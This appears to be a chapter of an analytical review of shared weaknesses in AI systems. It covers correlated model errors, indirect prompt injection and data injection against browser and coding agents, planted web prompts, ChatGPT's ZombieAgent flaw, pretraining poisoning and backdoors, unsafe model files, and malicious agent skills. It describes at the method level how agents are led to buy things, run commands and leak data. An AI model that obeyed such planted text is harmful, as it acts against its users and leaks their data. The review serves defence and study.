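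Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report no comparison group in which each model learned from a different teacher. If the number of attacks fell just as far in such a group, the shared teacher would not explain the drop. The six models in the smaller group also began as base models, with no safety training, so their results are weak evidence about products whose developers have worked hard on refusals.

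The attacker in these tests has big advantages. All the models are open, and the main attack method uses their internal probabilities, which a customer of a closed commercial service usually can't see in full. The tests also leave out the filters and account monitoring that surround a commercial model. The paper reports the same trend with other attack methods, including one that needs only the models' replies. But that comparison is weaker evidence, because the worst cases were selected separately for the original and distilled models.

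Upper bounds are also hard to compare. If the estimate falls after distillation, the true minimum may have fallen, or the procedure may have become better at finding attacks that already existed. Agreement between several attack methods makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Would more varied models help?

The obvious remedy for shared weaknesses is to use models that differ more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much this could help, although it covers ordinary errors, not those caused by attacks.

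Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms all use the same model for the same job description, they reject the same 75% of applicants. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Using different models helped a great deal, but the firms' rejections were still far from independent. The researchers acknowledge that some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been a poor fit for the job.

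Models with different names often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks would have matched 33% of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

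Changing provider made only a modest difference. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the first collection, and nearly 7 points more often in the second. The estimates also imply that two models one standard deviation above average accuracy would agree more often than an average pair, by about 13.5 points in the first collection and about 5 in the second. A company's name can also be a poor guide to where a model came from. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

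Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such figures mean. Even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards and adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

The researchers don't conclude that the models are independent, because difficulty is hard to measure. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will simply look difficult. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation fell to the level of noise, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement between models.

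The dispute over why one attack works on many models makes little difference to an attacker, who can use the same input either way, but it matters for the remedy. Replacing one model with another will help if shared training caused the failure, but won't help much if the input is hard for every current model.

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were hard for everyone. For example, suppose two programs each fail on 10% of inputs. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of inputs. But if each program fails independently on 20% of the harder half and never on the easier half,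 both fail on 4% of the harder half, or 2% of all inputs. Ghanem reports that two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failure.

The strongest recent evidence against mixing providers as a safeguard comes from simulated financial markets. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models respond to 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest across models. It was more similar between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues conclude that deploying models from more providers does not address the main cause of the similarity.

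The paper also shows why adding agents eventually stops helping. If each model's leftover behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, then the variance of the average of N models is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In its data, one model had a variance of 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so adding models could remove at most about half of the variance.

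The finding about providers is shakier than the one about capability. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but gives the number that took part as seven. If the seven came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Kim and colleagues, with tens of thousands of pairs, did find a small effect. Both studies indicate that buying from different companies is a weak way to get models that fail differently. Neither measured attacks, so inferring shared vulnerabilities from shared errors depends on evidence like that of Angell and colleagues.

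Variety also has drawbacks. If systems differ, an attacker who needs to break into only one has more kinds of target to choose from, and the weakest may be very weak. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attempt on the most vulnerable model was 17 times as likely to succeed as one on the most resistant. A customer who switched from the most resistant model to the most vulnerable for variety would take on a large risk to reduce a shared one. The effect on total losses depends on how strongly failures are correlated. In Kim and colleagues' job market, firms made their best hires with the newest and most accurate models, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can give conflicting answers about the same person, so developers may be able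 to add variety without losing accuracy.

The kind of variety probably matters more than the number of suppliers. In Ghanem's analysis, models from different vendors differ in post-training and sometimes in lineage, but typically share public training data. Products from different vendors may also run on the same agent software and search the same documents. A check that doesn't depend on a learned model can differ much more. For example, an ordinary program that stops an email assistant from writing to unknown addresses isn't affected by the phrasing that got past the assistant, though it covers only that one kind of harm. Angell and colleagues also favour safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers, although a classifier that is itself a language model may share the weakness.

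Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly instead of inferring it from the supplier's name. Suppose a company uses one model to write code and another to check it. The company can compare how often the checker misses the first model's faults with how often it misses faults from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of the first model's faults and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the checker offers much less protection than its general record suggests. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. An organisation that runs many agents could make the same comparison between them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six main ways such a system can fail.

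Even models with little else in common may read the same text. Ross and colleagues gave every agent in a simulated market the same commentary, which understated the asset's value. When AI agents did all the trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. This happened with all three models tested, although each market contained only one of them.

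## Planted instructions that reach every agent that reads them

The security company Palo Alto Networks points out that, with indirect prompt injection, a single malicious web page can influence AI systems that serve many users. After an agent reads a planted instruction, several other things have to go wrong before any harm occurs, and the available measurements cover different parts of that process.

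### The five stages of an attack

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant in their browser to summarise the reviews of a kettle, and an attacker wants the assistant to buy something instead.

The attacker first has to plant text where an assistant will read it, such as on their own page or in a review on someone else's. Neither involves breaking into anything. The text also has to stay there until an assistant reads it, so the attacker has a reason to hide it from people who might delete it.

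Next, the assistant has to retrieve the text and pass it to the model. The software that does this usually discards part of the page. Some agents keep only the plain text, while others keep the HTML, the code that sets out a page's structure and appearance. If the attacker's text is in a discarded part, the model never receives it.

For the attack to work, the model must then treat the text as an instruction. Models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, so whether they do so depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the context.

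After that, the agent needs a tool that can carry out the instruction. An assistant that can only summarise may still give a false summary, which is sometimes all the attacker wants. An agent can buy something only if it has access to an account with a means of payment and nothing blocks the purchase. Many agents ask the user for approval first, but this helps only if the user can tell what they are approving. Limits on an agent's permissions also take effect at this stage.

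Finally, the attacker needs a way to get data out, such as an email or web request the agent can send, or a payment service that will accept the transaction if the goal is money. Some attacks, such as deleting a user's files, skip this stage because nothing has to leave the machine.

The chance that the whole attack works is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose half of the assistants that visit the kettle page pass the planted review to their models, and 4% of those models follow it. If 10% of the misled assistants can buy things, and half of their users approve the purchase, one visit in 1,000 ends in a purchase. A defender can lower that rate by reducing the chance of success at any stage.

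### False facts instead of orders

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any orders. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which planted text looks like a fact that the agent has good reason to trust. The agent continues the user's task but does it wrongly because the text is false.

Some of the data in an agent's context comes from its tools, such as the name of an email's sender or the author of a comment. Other data, such as the body of an email, comes from the person who wrote the email. An ordinary program separates the two with exact rules about where each field begins and ends. A language model has to infer these boundaries, so it can mistake part of an email's body for a separate email from somebody else. If that separate email appears to come from the user's manager, the agent may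 act on a request the manager never made.

Choi and colleagues formally distinguish instruction injection from agent data injection. Let I be the instructions in the context, T the trusted data and U the untrusted data. The attacker's text, A, always arrives as part of U, so the model receives (I, T, U + A). In a successful instruction injection, the model responds roughly as it would to (I + A, T, U). In a successful agent data injection, it responds roughly as it would to (I, T + A, U). The instructions are unchanged in the second case, and the agent is still trying to do what the user asked.

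In a shopping test, the researchers used a fake review to make three browser agents press a "Buy Now" button when they were trying to open more reviews. The agents were Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked for the user's approval, but its message didn't specify which button it was about to press. The attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which labels the parts of a page with random references that an attacker can't easily predict.

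Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) had a similar problem. When a user asked for a fix recommended by a software project's maintainer, the agents ran a stranger's command because a forged comment made it look like the maintainer's. In a separate test, they accepted a malicious change to a project's code after reading a forged record of a code review that never took place. By default, these agents also ask for approval before they run a command, but they based the reasons they gave the user on the forged data, so the user would have seen little cause to refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied by the time the paper came out.

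Defences that look for commands can miss these attacks because they may contain no suspicious command. A forged sender's name, for example, isn't an instruction. Checking the agent's actions against the user's request doesn't help much either. If the user asked for the maintainer's fix and the agent applies what it takes to be that fix, the action matches the request.

Choi and colleagues tested several defences on a simulated agent running GPT-5.2. A filter on the agent's inputs detected 326 of 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. A second AI model that checked the agent's actions allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the forged data as the reason for only one of those referrals.

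With no added defence, the data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time and the instruction injections 0.2% of the time. These figures probably overstate the difference. The instruction injections came from an existing benchmark, and developers have trained recent models to resist such attacks, whereas Choi and colleagues wrote the data injections for their own study. Some data injections also counted as successes when the agent only gave a wrong answer, such as a total that included a fake transaction. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data, which is easy to discover for some products and hard for others.

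Only one of the defences stopped every data injection. It tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with data from outsiders, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Another defence adds random labels to the names of data fields. With it, the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks, but 28.7% of the attacks succeeded.

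### What people have planted on the web

Researchers can search public web pages for planted text, which makes the first stage of these attacks the easiest to measure. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages came from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The search found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches and kept only the 12,075 that were meant to instruct an AI system.

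The rest of the 15,387 confirmed instances came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Those searches targeted prompt injection directly, so only the Common Crawl results can show how common it is. In that archive, confirmed instances appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched.

This is a lower bound for explicit, text-based prompts. The search could miss unfamiliar wording, languages other than English, text inside images, and text that a website shows only to visitors that look like AI agents. It also leaves out most pages that require a login.

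Most of the prompts are copies or near-copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. This repetition makes it easier to detect known prompts by matching templates, but it also makes the number of instances a poor measure of how many people are planting them. One template appears 1,262 times on a single host (roughly, one website), and all 12,075 instances from Common Crawl come from 285 hosts.

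The researchers also classified the prompts by purpose. Some had more than one, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instances | Typical request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | Don't copy this text or train on it |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
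| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 80.6% of the prompts. 17.6% were in material that sites publish for others, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in users' comments. So the typical prompt comes from a site owner who wants to control what AI systems do with the page. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive prompts as offensive, but an owner who asks AI systems for random numbers may only be trying to spoil the results for companies that copy the site automatically.

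About 87% of the prompts were invisible to human visitors. Most of these were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and others were in text too faint or small to see. A site owner with a message for AI systems has little reason to show it to everyone else, so hiding a prompt isn't strong evidence of bad intentions. The prompts also tend to last. Of the pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a prompt at that time.

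Google has more recent figures, also from Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used a Gemini model to classify each match by purpose, and checked the results by hand. They found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, the number would roughly triple in a year, but three months is a short time to extrapolate from. Google's account also doesn't include the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

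Most of the planted prompts Google found were crude. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to go away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these mostly seemed to be experiments or jokes by individuals. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced methods for stealing data that security specialists had published in 2025. They expect attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate more of their work. Their search didn't cover most social media, where people have also planted prompts.

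Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a smaller collection with some nastier examples, ten live websites that the security company Forcepoint found. One contains complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another directs agents to a donation link. Others contain instructions to delete files or reveal a secret key that gives access to an online service. The page with the key request seems to refer to the hidden token that players look for in hacking contests, so it may belong to an exercise. Several of the ten are nearly harmless, including one with a request for a poem about corn.

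Sewani says every case ends with an agent taking a real action, but his evidence is the text on the pages, and he doesn't identify any agent that obeyed it. He also suggests that finding the same templates on several sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but say their data do not show coordination, and people copying an example from a blog post would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, says neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint sells protection against these attacks, which is another reason to be careful with its interpretation.

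In December 2025 Palo Alto Networks, which also sells such protection, reported a more determined attempt. A scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained 24 separate hidden prompts, apparently meant to persuade an AI system that reviews adverts to approve it. The company calls this the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review, but "attempted bypass" would be more accurate, because it also says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker. Its severity ratings rank prompts by what the attacker seems to want, from nonsense output up to data destruction, so a prompt can be rated critical without ever having worked.

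### How often models follow the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested the third stage, in which the model treats planted text as an instruction. They picked 100 different prompts from their collection, along with a page containing each one, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers then checked by hand whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

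| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | No usable output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate, 8%, was for small models reading plain text, and it comes from only three models, with about 24 successes in 300 trials. The 0.2% rate for full server responses is an average over all 13 models and represents about three successes in 1,300 trials. So both figures could change noticeably with a different sample of prompts.

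Khodayari and colleagues think models resist planted instructions better when they can see a page's structure, because the structure shows that the planted text is hidden. In plain text, the same words look like any other sentence on the page. But some of the low compliance rates occurred because models produced no summary, and so couldn't follow the instruction. HTML and full server responses were often too long for models to process, particularly small ones.

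Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. This adjustment may be too small, because the small models were both the easiest to mislead and the most likely to fail. About half of the prompts in the full collection were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Of the four forms, only the full server response is described as including headers. If any of the 100 prompts came from headers, the models reading plain text may never have received them, in which case the 3.9% would be an underestimate.

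Noticing a planted instruction didn't always protect a model from it. In six trials, the model warned about the instruction and then obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

If AI agents read pages with planted instructions a million times, they would follow the instructions 2,000 times at a compliance rate of 0.2% and 80,000 times at a rate of 8%. But an agent choosing addresses at random from the Common Crawl sample would have to read about 124 billion pages to come across a planted prompt a million times. Real agents don't browse at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found fewer prompts on the most popular sites. An attacker who emails a planted instruction to an assistant's user, however, doesn't have to wait for the assistant to find it on the web.

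Neither 2,000 nor 80,000 is an estimate of harm. The trials asked models to summarise pages and gave them no tools to act on what they read. They therefore didn't measure how often a planted instruction would lead an agent to spend money or send out private data. Most of the instructions were also fairly harmless, and only 13 of the 15,387 prompts aimed to steal data. If agents met prompts in those proportions and followed every kind equally often, about 68 of the 80,000 cases of compliance would involve attempted data theft, and some of those agents would have nothing secret to reveal.

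The number of agents that comply could also be far higher or lower than the example suggests, because the agents may not respond independently. The 8% is an average over 100 prompts and three models. If a million agents all run on the same model and read the same page, the result depends on how that model responds to one prompt, which it might follow nearly every time or almost never.

Attackers who target a particular product can also succeed much more often than average. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at Forcepoint in which a hidden instruction worked every time against an email summariser with no safeguards. The prompts on the web are mostly fixed, generic text written for any AI system that reads them, so their low success rate is weak evidence that attacks designed for a specific assistant would fail.

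### ZombieAgent

One attack designed specifically for ChatGPT, a widely used assistant, got through all five stages. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes several flaws it found in ChatGPT, which users can connect to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

In the main version, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions. When the user later asks ChatGPT to do something with their inbox, ChatGPT reads the attacker's email along with the others, follows the instructions, and sends private information to the attacker. The user doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The information leaves from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so security software on that computer has little chance of detecting the theft.

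Another version begins with a file that the user shares with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file get ChatGPT to save new entries in its memory, so that it also leaks information in later conversations. Radware also showed that altered memories could do damage without leaking data. For example, changing the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory could cause it to give harmful advice. A further version could spread itself to the user's email contacts.

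Radware had already reported a related flaw, ShadowLeak, which OpenAI learned of on 18 June 2025 and patched in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI had also limited how ChatGPT could open web links, to stop it from sending out data through them, but Radware researcher Zvika Babo got around the limit. He reported the new attack, ZombieAgent, on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. Three days later he sent an improved version that, according to Radware, worked every time. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack the next day, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

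Less information is available about the repair. Particle News, a news aggregator, says that ChatGPT no longer opens links from emails unless they appear in a well-known public index or the user supplied them directly, and that OpenAI tightened the rules for memory and connected services. If that is right, the main change closes a route for data to leave but doesn't stop the model from treating an email as an instruction. Babo says in eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* that the main risks of indirect prompt injection remain after the fix.

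It is unclear whether anyone used ZombieAgent against real people. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that data thefts happened before the patch, but Radware's own account describes only the researchers' demonstrations and names no victim. The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that there were none, because a user whose data leaked through OpenAI's servers would probably have seen nothing wrong. OpenAI is in a much better position than its users to detect such a leak.

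## Weaknesses in shared data, models, add-ons and servers

A flaw in training data, a model, a skill or a server can affect every product that depends on it, including products whose own developers made no mistake, whereas a planted web page affects only the agents that read it. The evidence for these flaws is uneven. Researchers have mostly demonstrated data poisoning on models they trained for the purpose, but attackers have already published skills that steal passwords.

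### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Developers take much of that data from the public web, so an attacker can publish poisoned pages and wait for developers to collect them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make bigger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. The experiment was the largest of its kind up to then, and the team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

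The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

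The researchers used perplexity to measure gibberish. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text with n tokens, the perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were about as hard to predict as picks from 50 equally likely options. The researchers had the models continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

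The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or about one in every 620,000 training tokens. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, as one earlier study assumed, those models would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

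The largest models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents as the smallest, mixed with more than 20 times as much clean text, yet the effect was no weaker. In Anthropic's charts for the 250-document runs, the smallest models had the smallest rise, about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution.

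A model that produces gibberish when its input contains an odd phrase is mostly a nuisance. Somebody could put the phrase on a website to stop AI systems from using the site. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model leak private data or write insecure code. Either would require teaching it something much more specific. Anthropic says that earlier researchers found behaviours such as writing insecure code harder to plant, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the most advanced models are much larger than any in the experiment.

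Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that weakened a model's refusals by poisoning its fine-tuning data, the smaller, chosen set of examples used for further training. The general public can't add to that set by publishing a web page. Developers often get some of the examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied that possibility less.

Backdoors can also fade. In another experiment, the researchers planted one that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. It worked almost every time at first, then less often as the model kept training on clean text. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they tried only three mixtures and didn't draw a general rule.

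Later training may remove even more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an attempt to make models favour one name over another by poisoning public discussions in their training data. A model with 65 million weights chose the favoured name 55.3% of the time without poison and 73.9% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of its training tokens. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the difference shrank from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15% of the original effect. These models are tiny by current standards, and a bias may fade differently from a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor before any such training, so their main result doesn't show how much of the backdoor would survive in a finished assistant.

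To affect an agent, the planted behaviour would have to survive all later training and then change how the agent uses real tools. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies of poisoned web text had tested only what chatbots write. It also cites Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors added during fine-tuning can survive later safety training. Later training sometimes removes planted behaviour, but developers can't assume that it will.

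An attacker must first get the text into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, more than the number of documents. It also argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, but it had an interest in that conclusion because it was explaining its own decision to publish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites newer work that found planted content can get through realistic systems for collecting web text.

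### Reused models

Developers who build on someone else's model often download it from Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, and use it unchanged or fine-tune it. Anything wrong with the downloaded file then affects them too.

A model file can be dangerous regardless of what the model has learned. Software saves a model as a file and rebuilds the model from that file when someone loads it. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, allow the file to contain commands that run during loading, so a developer who loads a malicious file could run an attacker's code before using the model. Safer formats exist, but the unsafe ones remain common.

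Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked the use of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. Some had files that could run code when loaded. Others had a backdoor built into the structure of the model's calculations, or unsafe operations that run while the model is working. The researchers searched public GitHub code for each model's exact name, looked for the names in applications hosted on Hugging Face, and used that site's records of which models developers had fine-tuned from which others.

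Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one public project. The main example is a small text sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. The database had flagged it because its file could run code when loaded.

| Where the models appeared | All flagged models | The sentiment classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code repositories | more than 5,000 | 449 |
| References in code | more than 21,000 | 594 |
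| Hosted applications | more than 1,200 | 82 |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 419 | 24 |

The classifier is one of thousands of flagged models, but it appears in nearly 9% of the repositories and accounts for almost 6% of the descendants. If other popular models have similar shares, replacing a small number of unsafe files would help many projects. Five of the 449 repositories where the classifier appears also distribute ready-to-run packages that include it, so people who install those packages get the model without choosing it.

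The flaw doesn't pass to every descendant. To fine-tune a model, a developer loads the original file, adjusts the weights and saves the result as a new file. If the new file is in a safe format, its users can load it without running hidden commands, although the developer already took that risk by loading the original. The weakness continues if the developer keeps the old format. Nguyen and colleagues say that only some of the classifier's 24 descendants inherited the unsafe format. A backdoor in the structure of the model's calculations would be more likely to survive fine-tuning, which normally changes only the weights.

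These figures measure exposure. A scanner can flag a file even if nobody planted harmful code in it, and a repository can contain a model's name without the project loading that model. Nguyen and colleagues note that a flagged file poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. However, their search covered only public code and exact names, so it missed private company software and any program that assembles a model's name from parts.

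The researchers studied how developers use the models by examining 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They looked for recurring patterns in how programs get from a model's name to the command that loads it. None of the patterns included checking where the model came from or making its file safe. Developers often relied on permissive default settings, and sometimes switched off a protection. Hugging Face displays scanners' warnings on its web pages, but these don't affect programs that download models automatically. Nguyen and colleagues therefore favour safer defaults in the software that loads models, which could protect developers who have never seen the warnings.

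### Skills and the ClawHavoc campaign

A skill can contain both instructions and programs, so it combines the risks of planted text and unsafe files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and that several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. A single malicious skill may therefore work in agents from several companies.

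Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024. A plugin's code ran on its maker's servers, and the plugin could perform only the operations on a declared list. OpenAI also required a review before publication. Anybody who can write instructions can make a skill, and the largest community marketplaces didn't require a security review. Skills also don't have to include an agent-enforced list of the files or services they need.

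Users typically approve a skill once, after which it can read and change files, download code and contact other computers without further approval. In December 2025, researchers showed that a skill could use this approval to run ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The damage depends on the agent. Li and colleagues report that the same skill runs inside an isolated environment on Anthropic's online service but can run with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation.

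Attackers soon used skills against real people. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps, quickly became popular in early 2026. Its users get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi Research examined 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. It named the campaign ClawHavoc.

Some of the skills used fake installation steps to trick people into running harmful commands. Others contained programs that steal passwords or let an attacker control the computer remotely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koi later raised its total to 824 as the marketplace grew. Li and colleagues report that the February 2026 campaign included at least 1,184 skills.

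ClawHub was growing while the count of malicious skills rose from 341 to 1,184, so the increase doesn't show that they became a larger share of all skills. Different ways of counting may also explain part of the increase. These counts also don't measure the number of attackers or victims, since one account can publish many skills and some skills may have had few users.

Li and colleagues also describe a later campaign, which ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. Its skills collected login keys and other credentials from developers' computers and from servers that build and test software automatically. These servers may reinstall the same add-on for every test, so the number of people affected could be much smaller than 1.7 million. But one stolen cloud credential may give access to a whole company's systems.

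Vulnerable skills are more common than malicious ones. In a January 2026 study that Li and colleagues cite, 26.1% of 42,447 skills had at least one security weakness. Many of these weaknesses may be honest mistakes, such as asking for more access than a task needs. An attacker could still exploit them, but the figure is not the share of skills that attack their users.

### Why skill scanners disagree

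ClawHub now scans skills automatically. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from a snapshot of the marketplace dated 31 May 2026. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of web addresses. A static analyser searches each skill's text and code for dangerous patterns. SkillSpector, from the chip company Nvidia, uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what the instructions would let an agent do.

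All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% had a warning from just one. The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. For example, two scanners that each flagged 100 skills, with 18 in common, would have an overlap of 18/182, or about 10%. The highest overlap for any pair of the three was 10.4%, only slightly more than chance would produce.

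Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners check for different things. A skill that tells an agent to read all the user's email and send a daily summary may contain no malware, so VirusTotal won't flag it. SkillSpector may still warn about the broad access, even if the skill does only what it claims. Conversely, a skill with harmless instructions could include an infected program.

The marketplace's final verdicts follow this division. An automated reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for nearly all the skills, uses the scanners' results and other information to label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the malicious ones.

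These figures show how hard it is to combine the results of three scanners into one decision. If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three flagged, it would stop at most 14 of the 206 malicious ones, because SkillSpector missed the rest. Blocking every skill with a warning from any scanner would remove at least 19,223 skills, or 28% of the collection, and many of those may be legitimate.

The verdicts are a weak standard for judging the scanners, though, because the reviewer sees the scanners' results before it decides. VirusTotal's good record on malicious skills may partly reflect the reviewer's trust in it. Koc and colleagues treat the labels as provisional and plan to have people check a sample, with extra attention to disputed cases. Several of the researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and the others work for Nvidia. Comparing the 206 malicious verdicts with Koi's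 341 also can't show that the marketplace became safer, because Koi used a different method and a snapshot of public skills would leave out any that ClawHub had already removed.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined a later and larger sample, audit reports for about 85,000 skills, which had the same problem. SkillSpector had at least one finding, however minor, for 91.4% of the skills it checked, compared with 55.2% for a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. SkillSpector advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills it checked. Users who see a warning on nearly every skill will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

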